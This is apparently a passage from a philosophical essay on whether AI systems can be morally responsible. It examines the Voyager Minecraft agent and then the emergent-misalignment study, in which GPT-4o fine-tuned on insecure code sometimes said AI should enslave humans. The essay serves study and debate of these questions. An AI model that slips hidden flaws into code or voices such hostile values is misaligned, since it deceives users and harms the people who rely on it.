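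A system's actual beliefs may not be the right ones to use when judging responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Neither escapes blame through ignorance, so their blame should be judged by the probabilities they ought to have assigned. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out both standards, one requiring actual knowledge of the facts and the other only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

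If responsibility requires actual knowledge, a machine that never estimates the harm it might do can never be responsible for that harm. A foreseeability standard would allow such a machine to be held responsible, but it requires deciding what the machine ought to have known. The doctor could have read the warnings, but a learned system did not choose its training data. If the data left out something important, the fault lies more naturally with the people who chose the data.

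One can also record what a system did without deciding what it knew. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) distinguishes causal, informational and motivational responsibility, in a logic that covers action, knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. A classifier could be causally responsible for a poisoning in this sense even if the other two kinds were undecided or did not apply.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) assigns responsibility for an AI agent's harms to the parties that deploy it. For each harm, every party receives a weight between 0 and 1 based on its causal contribution and what it could reasonably have foreseen. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, so the total is always 1. This closes responsibility gaps by design, but it also means that the parties divide a fixed amount of responsibility. If two companies would each have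 caused a harm alone, each must bear less than full responsibility, whereas in Braham and van Hees's theory a second sniper does not reduce the first sniper's responsibility.

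## An AI agent playing Minecraft: does it act and choose?

Voyager was an early language-model agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. It played the video game Minecraft in 2023, and nobody told it which task to do next. It did no harm that anyone needs to answer for, but it is a good first case because the hard question is whether it meets the agency condition.

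### How Voyager works

Minecraft has no storyline and no final goal. Players explore a landscape, collect materials and make tools, starting with wood and moving on to stone, iron and diamond. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to the game. Their software sent the model text and used the text it returned. They did not train the model further and had no access to its parameters.

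The software sends GPT-4 a description of the character's situation, including its possessions, health and nearby blocks and creatures, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. The prompt also includes an overall goal that the researchers wrote, "to discover as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 replies with a task, such as making a stone shovel. The software then prompts GPT-4 for code that will do the task, and runs that code in the game.

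If the code fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and tries again. Once it wrote code to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. When the error message showed that there was no such item, GPT-4 rewrote the code to make a wooden axe. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and suggests changes if it is not. After four unsuccessful rounds, the software requests a different task.

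When a program works, Voyager stores it in a "skill library" with a short description. For each new task, it looks up the five most relevant programs, and new programs can include old ones. Voyager is therefore an adaptive system, although its language model stays the same.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other systems the researchers tested. It took 6 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program that the researchers adapted to the game. Voyager was also the only system to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs.

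### List's three conditions for free will

Martela (2025) argued in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that Voyager has "functional" free will, meaning that we cannot understand or predict its behavior without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He does not claim that it has "physical" free will, which would require its intentions to alter the physical chain of causes. His other example is Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. The Debrief reported that he examined only these two systems, though he expects his approach to apply broadly to generative AI.

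Martela's three conditions come from the philosopher Christian List. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that something has free will if and only if it has:

- **intentional agency**: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- **alternative possibilities**: there are sometimes different courses of action that it could take;
- **causal control**: its intentions, or similar states, make the difference to what it does.

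List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. He takes this method from Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For Dennett, if this works well enough, the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question. List also allows a more cautious reading, on which a successful explanation is only evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but is not the ability itself.

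Voyager fits the criteria for intentional agency well. If we know that it has a wooden pickaxe, is standing next to some stone and is looking for new items, we can make a good guess at its next task. In principle, someone could calculate the task from GPT-4's internal numbers, but we would not learn much from the calculation about why Voyager chose it.

The second condition then follows almost automatically. When we explain behaviour by goals, we say that the agent had several options, compared them against what it wanted, and took one. For example, we ask why Voyager mined iron rather than going fishing. List argues that such an explanation already assumes alternatives, just as an economist who explains what people buy assumes that they could have bought something else.

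For causal control, List requires that the agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and that it would perform the action again with the same intention in similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention to vote yes meets both requirements, but the exact state of every neuron is too specific to meet the second. Voyager is unusually easy to check because its intended task is written down. One could replace "make a stone shovel" with "catch a fish" and see whether the code changed. One could also keep the shovel task but reword the rest of the prompt, and see whether GPT-4 still wrote code for a shovel.

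List and Dung differ on how good the explanation has to be. List considers a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one. We could say that it chooses its moves, or describe it as a rule that takes each position to the next. Since the second description works just as well and is arguably simpler, List concludes that the chess computer has no free will. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is more willing to attribute goals to such programs, and thinks that we can sometimes understand one better by saying that it wants to capture the queen.

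List also relaxed the wording of his test. The first version, from 2024, required that it be "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as an agent, while the final version, from August 2025, requires "good explanatory reasons" to do so. Voyager easily passes the later test. Under the earlier one, a sceptic could say that GPT-4 only continues text plausibly, and that the text it receives happens to describe someone who wants to discover things. But to predict the continuation, we would still have to ask what someone with that goal would do next. The sceptic therefore has to mention goals too, but can attribute them to a character in the text rather than to the machine. Our predictions would be the same either way, but the difference could matter a great deal to whether there is anyone to blame.

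### Could a deterministic program have done otherwise?

A computer program in a given state, with a given input, can normally do only one thing, which seems to rule out alternatives. Some compatibilists, who think that free will is possible even if everything is determined, avoid this problem by saying that free will does not require alternatives. Dennett once cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could "do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. List replies that Luther could have renounced it, but not without abandoning his values. Since List still thinks free will requires alternatives, he has to explain how a deterministic system can have them.

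He does so by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose we describe Voyager as having a stone pickaxe, standing between a river and some iron ore, and wanting new items. Many exact states of the computer fit this description. They might differ, for example, in the wording of the list of past tasks. In some of these states GPT-4 will suggest fishing next, and in others mining. The high-level description therefore leaves both options open, even though each exact state has only one possible successor.

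Let *f*(*s*) be the action that follows from the exact state *s*, and let *M* be the set of exact states that fit a high-level description. Voyager has an alternative in *M* if *M* contains two states *s* and *s*′ for which *f*(*s*) and *f*(*s*′) are different actions. List says the possibilities that matter for free will are those at the level of description where we explain the system as an agent. He thinks the same is true of people, who may have alternatives even if the brain is deterministic.

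One might object that this makes alternatives too easy to come by. A coin in the air can land either way if we say only that somebody tossed it, even if the laws of physics have already settled the result. List can answer that the coin fails the first condition, because we gain nothing by explaining it as an agent. But then the second condition adds little to the first, because almost anything we have reason to explain as an agent will have alternatives in this sense. Someone who thinks that free will requires a truly open future will still object that only our description leaves the future open.

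Predictability is less of a problem. Because List dislikes alcohol, his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he still chooses it. Voyager could likewise be choosing when its actions are predictable.

### How List's conditions differ from the conditions for blame

List's three conditions do not correspond to Braham and van Hees's three, although the two sets sound alike. Suppose someone connects Voyager to a shared Minecraft server. Voyager needs cobblestone and digs some out of a nearby wall. The wall is a dam that another player built, and the water washes away her crops.

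| List's condition | Nearest condition in Braham and van Hees | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency: Voyager pursues goals | Agency: the digging was an autonomous agent's own choice | Theirs usually includes telling right from wrong |
| Causal control: its intention produced the digging | Causal relevancy: the digging contributed to the flood | List links intentions to actions, and they link actions to outcomes |
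| Alternative possibilities: it could have done something else | Avoidance opportunity: it could reasonably have done something less likely to contribute to the flood | List's alternatives only have to exist |

Voyager could have causal control without causal relevancy, or the reverse. If the dam had already burst and the crops were gone, Voyager would have controlled its digging but would not have caused the loss. If Voyager had been trying to fish and a fault in the software that moves the character had made it hit the dam, the digging would have caused the flood, but no intention of Voyager's would have produced the digging. On Braham and van Hees's theory, Voyager would be excused in this second case because the agency condition requires conduct to come from the agent's own choice. Despite its name, List's causal control therefore belongs under their agency condition rather than their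 causal relevancy condition.

The two requirements about alternatives differ just as much. Braham and van Hees require a reasonable alternative, which the bank teller in their example lacks because she could defy the robber only at the risk of her life. She still has an alternative in List's sense. Braham and van Hees's condition also concerns one particular outcome, whereas List describes a general capacity and says only that a free agent *sometimes* has alternatives.

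All three of List's conditions for free will, then, help to show that something is an agent. The other two conditions for blame, causal relevancy and avoidance opportunity, remain to be checked. List's conditions don't fully establish even the agency that blame requires, because he says moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks many animals have free will but lack this capacity. Martela also treats it as additional to free will. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he urges AI developers to know enough moral philosophy to teach their systems how to make the right choices.

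### A causal test of agency

People may disagree about which explanation of a system is best. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

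Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor, which can go left or right to look for cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Suppose we now change the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap over. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will start going left, which is evidence that it was going right in order to get the cheese.

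The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If we altered the ice for a single trial without warning, the mouse would go right as usual, and this would not show that it lacked a goal. A second check tests whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer affect that choice.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by trial and error. The training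 process is an agent because it adapts, but the finished system generally is not, because its behaviour is fixed once training ends.

GPT-4's training passes in this way, since different training would have produced a different model. But the training was not directed at collecting things in Minecraft, so knowing what it was directed at doesn't help much in deciding whether Voyager had that goal.

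GPT-4's internal numbers stay fixed while it is in use, but Voyager as a whole can still adapt. Suppose we changed the game so that furnaces required iron instead of stone. Voyager's stored program for making a furnace would fail, the game would report that iron was missing, and GPT-4 would probably write a program that fetched some. Wang and colleagues did not run this experiment, but the acacia axe is a small example of the same kind of adaptation. Neither the stored program alone nor GPT-4 without the error message would have adapted.

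MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who continue this line of work, point out that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They note that a language model can learn some things from its prompt. So a system with fixed internal numbers can still adapt, as Voyager does within a few rounds of play.

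Voyager is less certain to pass the second check. Suppose its code no longer affected the game, and the prompt included this fact. An agent that wanted iron would no longer care about the furnace recipe. GPT-4 might still write code to fit the latest recipe, because it is good at producing suitable code for whatever prompt it is given. Wang and colleagues' results do not settle this, so the evidence that Voyager passes the causal test is good but incomplete.

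### Which part is the agent?

So far "Voyager" has meant the whole system, but we could also ask about GPT-4's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or a single running copy of the model. If somebody blamed Voyager for the flood, it would matter which of these they were blaming.

The model's weights are a poor candidate for the agent. They do nothing until a computer runs them, and while Voyager was playing Minecraft, the same model was also answering other people's unrelated questions. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would have been doing all of this at once, and it would share the blame for a flood in one game.

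A single running copy, by contrast, does too little. Each request to GPT-4 starts afresh, with only the text that the software includes. One request produces the task, another produces the code, and a third checks the result, so no single copy both forms the intention and carries it out.

This leaves the whole system, which includes the model, the software around it and the stored records. List would agree, because he attributes free will to the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, just as a person, rather than a brain, makes choices. The whole system is also the smallest candidate that keeps a record of what it has done, picks a task, acts and finds out what happened.

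Even so, one could count the agents differently. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager as three agents: one chooses tasks, one writes code and one checks the results. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar system, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed causal model of this system has two agents with different goals, because the actor only follows the critic's advice and the critic only tries to predict accurately. A simpler model has one agent trying to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, and say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables we include. Similarly, in Braham and van Hees's games, the modeller decides who the players are.

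The skill library is a borderline part of the agent. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but needed more rounds. AutoGPT succeeded in none on its own and in 4 with Voyager's library. The library therefore helps Voyager but is not essential, and other systems can use it. It is more like a set of tools than a person's memory of their life. If the run that broke the dam ended and ten new runs started with copies of its library, it would be strange to blame all ten for the flood.

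List quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that such machines do not act independently, but in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. This raises the question of whether the people should be included as part of the agent. List replies that a system may act as an agent once someone has activated it, and compares its idle periods to an animal's hibernation. This fits Voyager, which had to be started but then continued by itself. It is harder to separate people from machines with the causal test. Kenton and colleagues admit that when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, their method wrongly classes them as one agent.

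### Is sampling a kind of choice?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not the kind of agents that can be morally responsible. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, the same prompt may lead to different answers. Keshet says that this randomness does not make anyone the author of the result, even though it can look like a choice between alternatives. For example, a person who decided everything by rolling dice would not be freer than other people.

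He is right about this, but the point barely weakens List's or Martela's position. List's alternatives come from the level of description, not from randomness, and exist even in a deterministic system. Voyager also used very little randomness. Wang and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0 for everything except the choice of tasks, so the software took the most probable token. For the choice of tasks, they set it to 0.1.

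Keshet's more important objection concerns meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way in which a thought is *about* something. When a person thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If it shows the wrong number, it is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet says that a language model is like the thermometer because its meaning comes from the people who wrote its training data and the people who read its answers.

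Keshet also says that a model does not stand by what it produces. A person who makes a promise can keep it, regret it or admit that she broke it. A model may write that people should keep their promises and later write a defence of breaking them, without treating either as its own view. For Keshet, only an agent that can make its own commitments can be responsible. He applies the same objection to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because they select among pieces of text without recognising any of them as reasons.

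One can reply with List's point about levels. GPT-4 may only calculate probabilities, but a brain may only pass signals between cells, and we do not conclude from this that people have no beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model may develop something like beliefs during training because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict text. Keshet says his argument leaves open whether thoughts have a physical basis, so he can accept that they do. But he denies that the usefulness of describing a system in terms of beliefs shows that those beliefs mean anything *to the system*.

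Voyager is a slightly better candidate than the models Keshet mostly has in mind, because its words are connected to something outside the text. When GPT-4 wrote code for an acacia axe, the game rejected it, and GPT-4 corrected the code. Its first attempt looks more like a mistake than a faulty thermometer's reading does. But Voyager received its information about the game as text, and the game's designers and the researchers decided what the words referred to. The connection therefore weakens Keshet's comparison but does not refute it.

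Keshet also accepts that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided that the agent responds to reasons. The causal test is relevant because it measures whether behaviour changes when the reasons for it change. If the recipe for a furnace changed to require iron, Voyager would have a reason to fetch some, and it probably would. Keshet would answer that responding to a fact is not the same as recognising it as a reason. The distinction is fair, but he does not say how an outside observer could tell that a system recognises reasons. His case is strongest on commitments, where we can at least look for behaviour such as defending a decision or admitting that it was wrong.

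### What List's critics add

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List on different grounds. It argues that his three conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention, and that genuine free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals. It adds that this ability depends on consciousness, and that no present system has it. It also warns that if we say an AI system has free will, its developers may excuse themselves by saying that the system made the decision.

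Some of this is unfair to List. He clearly separates free will from moral responsibility. His third condition also requires intentions to make a causal difference, so he does not treat them as mere summaries of lower-level processes, contrary to what the article claims. Under Braham and van Hees's theory, the developers would not escape responsibility by blaming the machine.

The objection about goals is stronger. People can question a goal that their parents gave them, and sometimes give it up. Voyager's overall goal is a sentence that the software inserts every time it asks GPT-4 for a task. Voyager can decide to look for iron instead of fish, but nothing in its design lets it decide that discovering new things is a waste of time, or that it should leave other players' walls alone. The objection need not require agents to create all their goals from nothing, which no human does. List rightly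 rejects any requirement that we control everything that made us who we are.

Dung measures agency along five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without being prompted, affecting the world without human help, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. Voyager pursues goals and, once started, keeps going by itself. It plans to some extent, since it makes wooden tools before stone ones. It affects only a virtual world, which Dung counts as a low level of efficacy. To act for reasons, he suggests, a system should have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons, and then endorse or revise them. Voyager's critic checks whether the shovel exists, but never whether making it was a good idea. List and Martela test roughly for whether a system can be explained in terms of goals, which Dung regards as only a minimal form of agency.

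### Three verdicts on Voyager

Voyager does not meet the agency condition. It acts and chooses in List's sense, and probably in the sense of the causal test too. It would also fit Braham and van Hees's thin, formal description of a player, but not their richer picture of an agent who reflects on desires and can usually tell right from wrong. GPT-4 can write about right and wrong when asked, but Voyager does not use that ability to decide what to do. A different language-model agent might check its plans against moral considerations and change its goals as a result. The argument against Voyager would not automatically apply to that agent, but Keshet's argument would if he is right that the agent's words could have no meaning for it.

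In the imagined case, Voyager meets the **causal relevancy** condition because its digging passes the NESS test. The digging, the water behind the dam and the crops below it were together enough to bring about the flood, and the water and crops would not have been enough without the digging. The condition does not depend on whether Voyager intended the flood or is an agent.

Voyager meets the avoidance-opportunity condition in form only. If there was ordinary stone on a hillside nearby, Voyager could have dug there with little extra effort and much less risk of contributing to a flood. One could reasonably demand this of a human player, but it is hardly an eligible alternative for Voyager, which cannot take such a demand into account unless somebody adds it to the prompt.

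Voyager would therefore not be morally responsible for the flood. The person who connected it to the shared server might be, if she could have kept it away from other people's buildings and had reason to expect it to dig them up.

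## A model fine-tuned on insecure code: are its values its own?

Voyager's makers wrote the goal it pursued into its prompt, but in early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI produced a language model that expressed hostile values nobody had written down or asked for. Some philosophers hold that no machine's conduct can be its own in the way the agency condition requires, because its makers decide what it wants. Betley's model is a useful test of that argument.

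### The experiment

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. None of the examples mentions its flaw.

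The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley's team named emergent misalignment. For example, it responded to a request for its philosophical thoughts by stating that AI should enslave humans, and to a question about what to do when bored by suggesting taking expired medication.

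The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the team selected because the answers were interesting, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance. GPT-4o almost never gave such answers before the fine-tuning. Even on the selected questions, the fine-tuned model usually answered decently, and its answer to the same question could be decent one time and vicious the next.

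Betley's team also trained a model on nearly identical insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the hostility.

Later work complicates this result. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model. Another model, used as a judge, rated 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the answers misaligned after training on the ordinary insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the code for teaching. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests a related method, in which every training example includes an instruction to be a malicious assistant. This is meant to limit bad behaviour to cases where that instruction is given. But a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way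 still gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, including harmless ones.

The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The effect tended to appear late, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In five of the seven training runs that showed it, stopping training early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on harmful medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40 per cent of the time.

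### How a lesson about code spreads

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which it can only do well by imitating many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Any further training example then works like evidence about the Assistant's character.

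Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the Assistant a 0.01 probability of being malicious. A malicious character would slip flaws into the code with a probability of 0.8, and a helpful one would do so by mistake with a probability of 0.02. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice rises to

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29.

If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, a helpful character would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 0.01. This would explain the control run. Marks and colleagues doubt that training works exactly like updating on evidence, but they find the comparison useful.

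Studies of the models' internal activity give this account some support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern of activity they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found a comparable structure in a model not yet trained to misbehave. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

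In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such patterns to stories about villains and domination among a million web documents. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. If they are right about the source, the hostile values came from many writers, none of whom was trying to give values to a machine.

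Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They recorded the original model's activity on the training prompts as lists of numbers and averaged these into a single list, *c*. For a new prompt with activity *h*, they measured

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. No such pattern appeared when they simply instructed a model to be evil. Changing the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average, although the content stayed the same.

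The change may also be shallow. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reversed it with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared when the team made the answers equally long.

It is also unclear whose values these would be. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. In the other, the model is more like an operating system, and only the character has aims. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a *user's* message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. It gave an 88 per cent probability to the side that led to a task it prefers, and 1 per cent to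 the side that led to a task it avoids. The Assistant's preferences had affected words that were not the Assistant's, but Marks and colleagues do not think this shows which view is right. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another doubt by proposing that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep any character consistent.

### Design as hidden manipulation

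Even if the fine-tuned model were one thing with hostile values, Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, would deny that it could be responsible. He allows that machines may be able to weigh options, represent the world and recognise harm, but objects that their makers fixed the beliefs and desires that guide their choices.

The term "covert nonconstraining control" comes from the philosopher Robert Kane. A gunman's control is constraining because he makes his victim do something the victim doesn't want to do. Under nonconstraining control, the victim does what he wants, but someone else has arranged what he wants. The control is covert if the victim doesn't know about it. For example, a therapist might secretly hypnotise a patient into despising his brother, and the patient, after careful thought, might then cut the brother out of his will. Nobody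 forced the patient, and he acted on his own desires, yet it seems wrong to blame him.

Courtenage distinguishes this from a lack of options. If someone secretly makes sure that everything you can do will hurt Zoe, you may still be responsible for hurting her, because you may have wanted to. If they instead make you unable to think of doing anything else, you are not responsible. Courtenage argues that design controls machines in this second way. A program that picks employees for promotion gets its goal, its picture of the world and its way of ranking options from its makers, who would have no use for it otherwise. Adding some randomness would not free the program, since the randomness would be part of the design. Letting it rewrite its own code would not free it either, since it would judge the changes by standards that the design supplied. He adds that tests like List's, which ask whether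 we can best explain a system as an agent, cannot detect this kind of control because it does not show in behaviour.

People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because they consist partly of people, whose free will lies outside the design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about rivers, whatever the founders intended. The design therefore controls the company only partly, and in his view only total manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it in this way.

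Courtenage also makes an exception for weak design. Suppose engineers build a robot to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from happy people. The engineers may have determined so little of its behaviour that its actions are its own. Courtenage thinks there could be a threshold beyond which a machine would be free enough to be responsible, but he does not say where it is.

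Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), reach a similar conclusion from the machine's history. They observe that when philosophers name an ability that robots lack, engineers promise to add it to the next version. So they suppose that robots have every such ability, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on their own values, and argue that this may still not be enough for responsibility. They rely on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she has come to value the work above almost everything else. Beth is an equally gifted but more relaxed colleague, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two now think alike, but only Ann governs herself, because of how each came by her values. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues more firmly that robots, as products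 of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

### When nobody chose the values

The comparison with manipulation fits an ordinary product quite well, but Betley's model much less well. Courtenage treats design as manipulation because it directs a machine towards its makers' goal, and under covert nonconstraining control the victim does what the controller wants. OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant and trained GPT-4o to be one. Betley's team wanted a model that wrote insecure code, but the model they got also talked of enslaving people, which nobody wanted.

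Courtenage could reply that the training was still part of the design and that the hostile values came from it. But "design" would then cover everything that results from making a machine, including its makers' mistakes, and a mistake is not much like a manipulator. The exception for weak design does not clearly apply either. Nobody specified what Betley's model should think of humans, but the model did not work that out for itself, unlike the happy robot, which had to work out how to pursue a general aim. The model's opinions changed as the training adjusted its parameters.

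*Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) discusses a thought experiment by Xiaofei Liu that fits this situation. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals are random, but they shape his character and values, and he reasons as well as anybody else. He then plans and commits a murder. If manipulated people are innocent because somebody else was in control, Plum has no such excuse, and Liu accepts that he is responsible. On what De Marco calls bypassing views, Plum's responsibility depends on whether he acquired his values in a way that bypassed his capacity to assess, endorse or revise them, not on whether a person or an accident caused this.

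Bypassing views seem the better choice for machines. Betley's team did not expect the hostile values, but researchers who later repeated the training were trying to produce them. Suppose one of these later models matched the original parameter for parameter. If only a manipulator can excuse, the later model is excused and the original is not, although both would give the same answers for the same reasons. Unlike Ann and Beth, the two models acquired their values in the same way and differ only in what the researchers intended. It is hard to see how that difference could make only one of them a fitting target of blame. The lack of a plan therefore does little to show that the original model's values are its own, since an accident played the role that a manipulator would have.

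The lack of a plan matters more for the people involved. Betley's team could not have looked up the effect in 2024, but a company that fine-tunes a model on flawed code today can look it up, test for it and stop the training early.

### People do not choose their upbringing

One reply is that people do not choose their genes, parents or first language either, and much of what shapes children does so before they can assess anything. If this does not excuse adults, it is not obvious why training should excuse a machine.

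Derk Pereboom uses the similarity between manipulation and ordinary causes to argue that nobody is responsible if causes determine everything we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* introduces his four-case argument, which begins with a man who decides to kill because scientists are stimulating his brain from moment to moment. In the second case, scientists program him only at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing makes him what he is, and in the last, he is an ordinary person in a world where causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no point in the series where responsibility could begin. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, objects to the first case, arguing that a person exercises no agency at all when someone else intervenes directly in the process behind the action. Fine-tuning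 ends before the model answers anyone, so it resembles the two middle cases more than the first.

Some philosophers accept that even manipulated people are responsible, a position known as the hard line. On that view, a machine's design is no excuse either. Pereboom's own conclusion would excuse both machines and people. Courtenage therefore needs a relevant difference between design and upbringing, and his point about self-modification does not provide one. A machine may be unable to judge its design independently of that design, but people also judge their upbringing by standards it helped to form. His argument is stronger when he follows the philosopher Michael Garnett, who suggests that other people's influence on us can be weak enough for us to be responsible for ourselves. The difference between design and upbringing is then one of degree, and being designed does not in itself rule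 out responsibility.

Bypassing views also need a limit, since advertisements and moods influence all of us without our assessing them. De Marco describes Mele's example of Carl, who has given up snacks but sometimes gives in to a moderate craving. Carl is no less responsible if a hidden message caused the craving. Mele rules out direct responsibility only in a much more drastic situation:

- the person's long-standing values kept him from even wanting to do such a thing;
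- he was responsible for having those values;
- something suddenly and radically changed them without his consent, bypassing his control;
- the change left him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of other newly implanted values.

Betley's model changed suddenly and without its consent. But GPT-4o was hardly responsible for its earlier, polite values, which also came from training. Some of those values evidently survived, since most of the answers were still decent. Mele excuses Beth because she lost values that she had made her own. The model had no such values to lose, so the excuse, taken strictly, does not cover it. That does not make the model responsible, however, and the more important question is what it can do about the values it has.

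Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story about a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and after a long crisis becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him his first values, but he was later able to reject them. Betley's model could describe its faults, rating the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment with human values at 40. But these ratings did not lead it to change, and the successful reversals came from researchers who retrained it.

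### Does the model respond to reasons?

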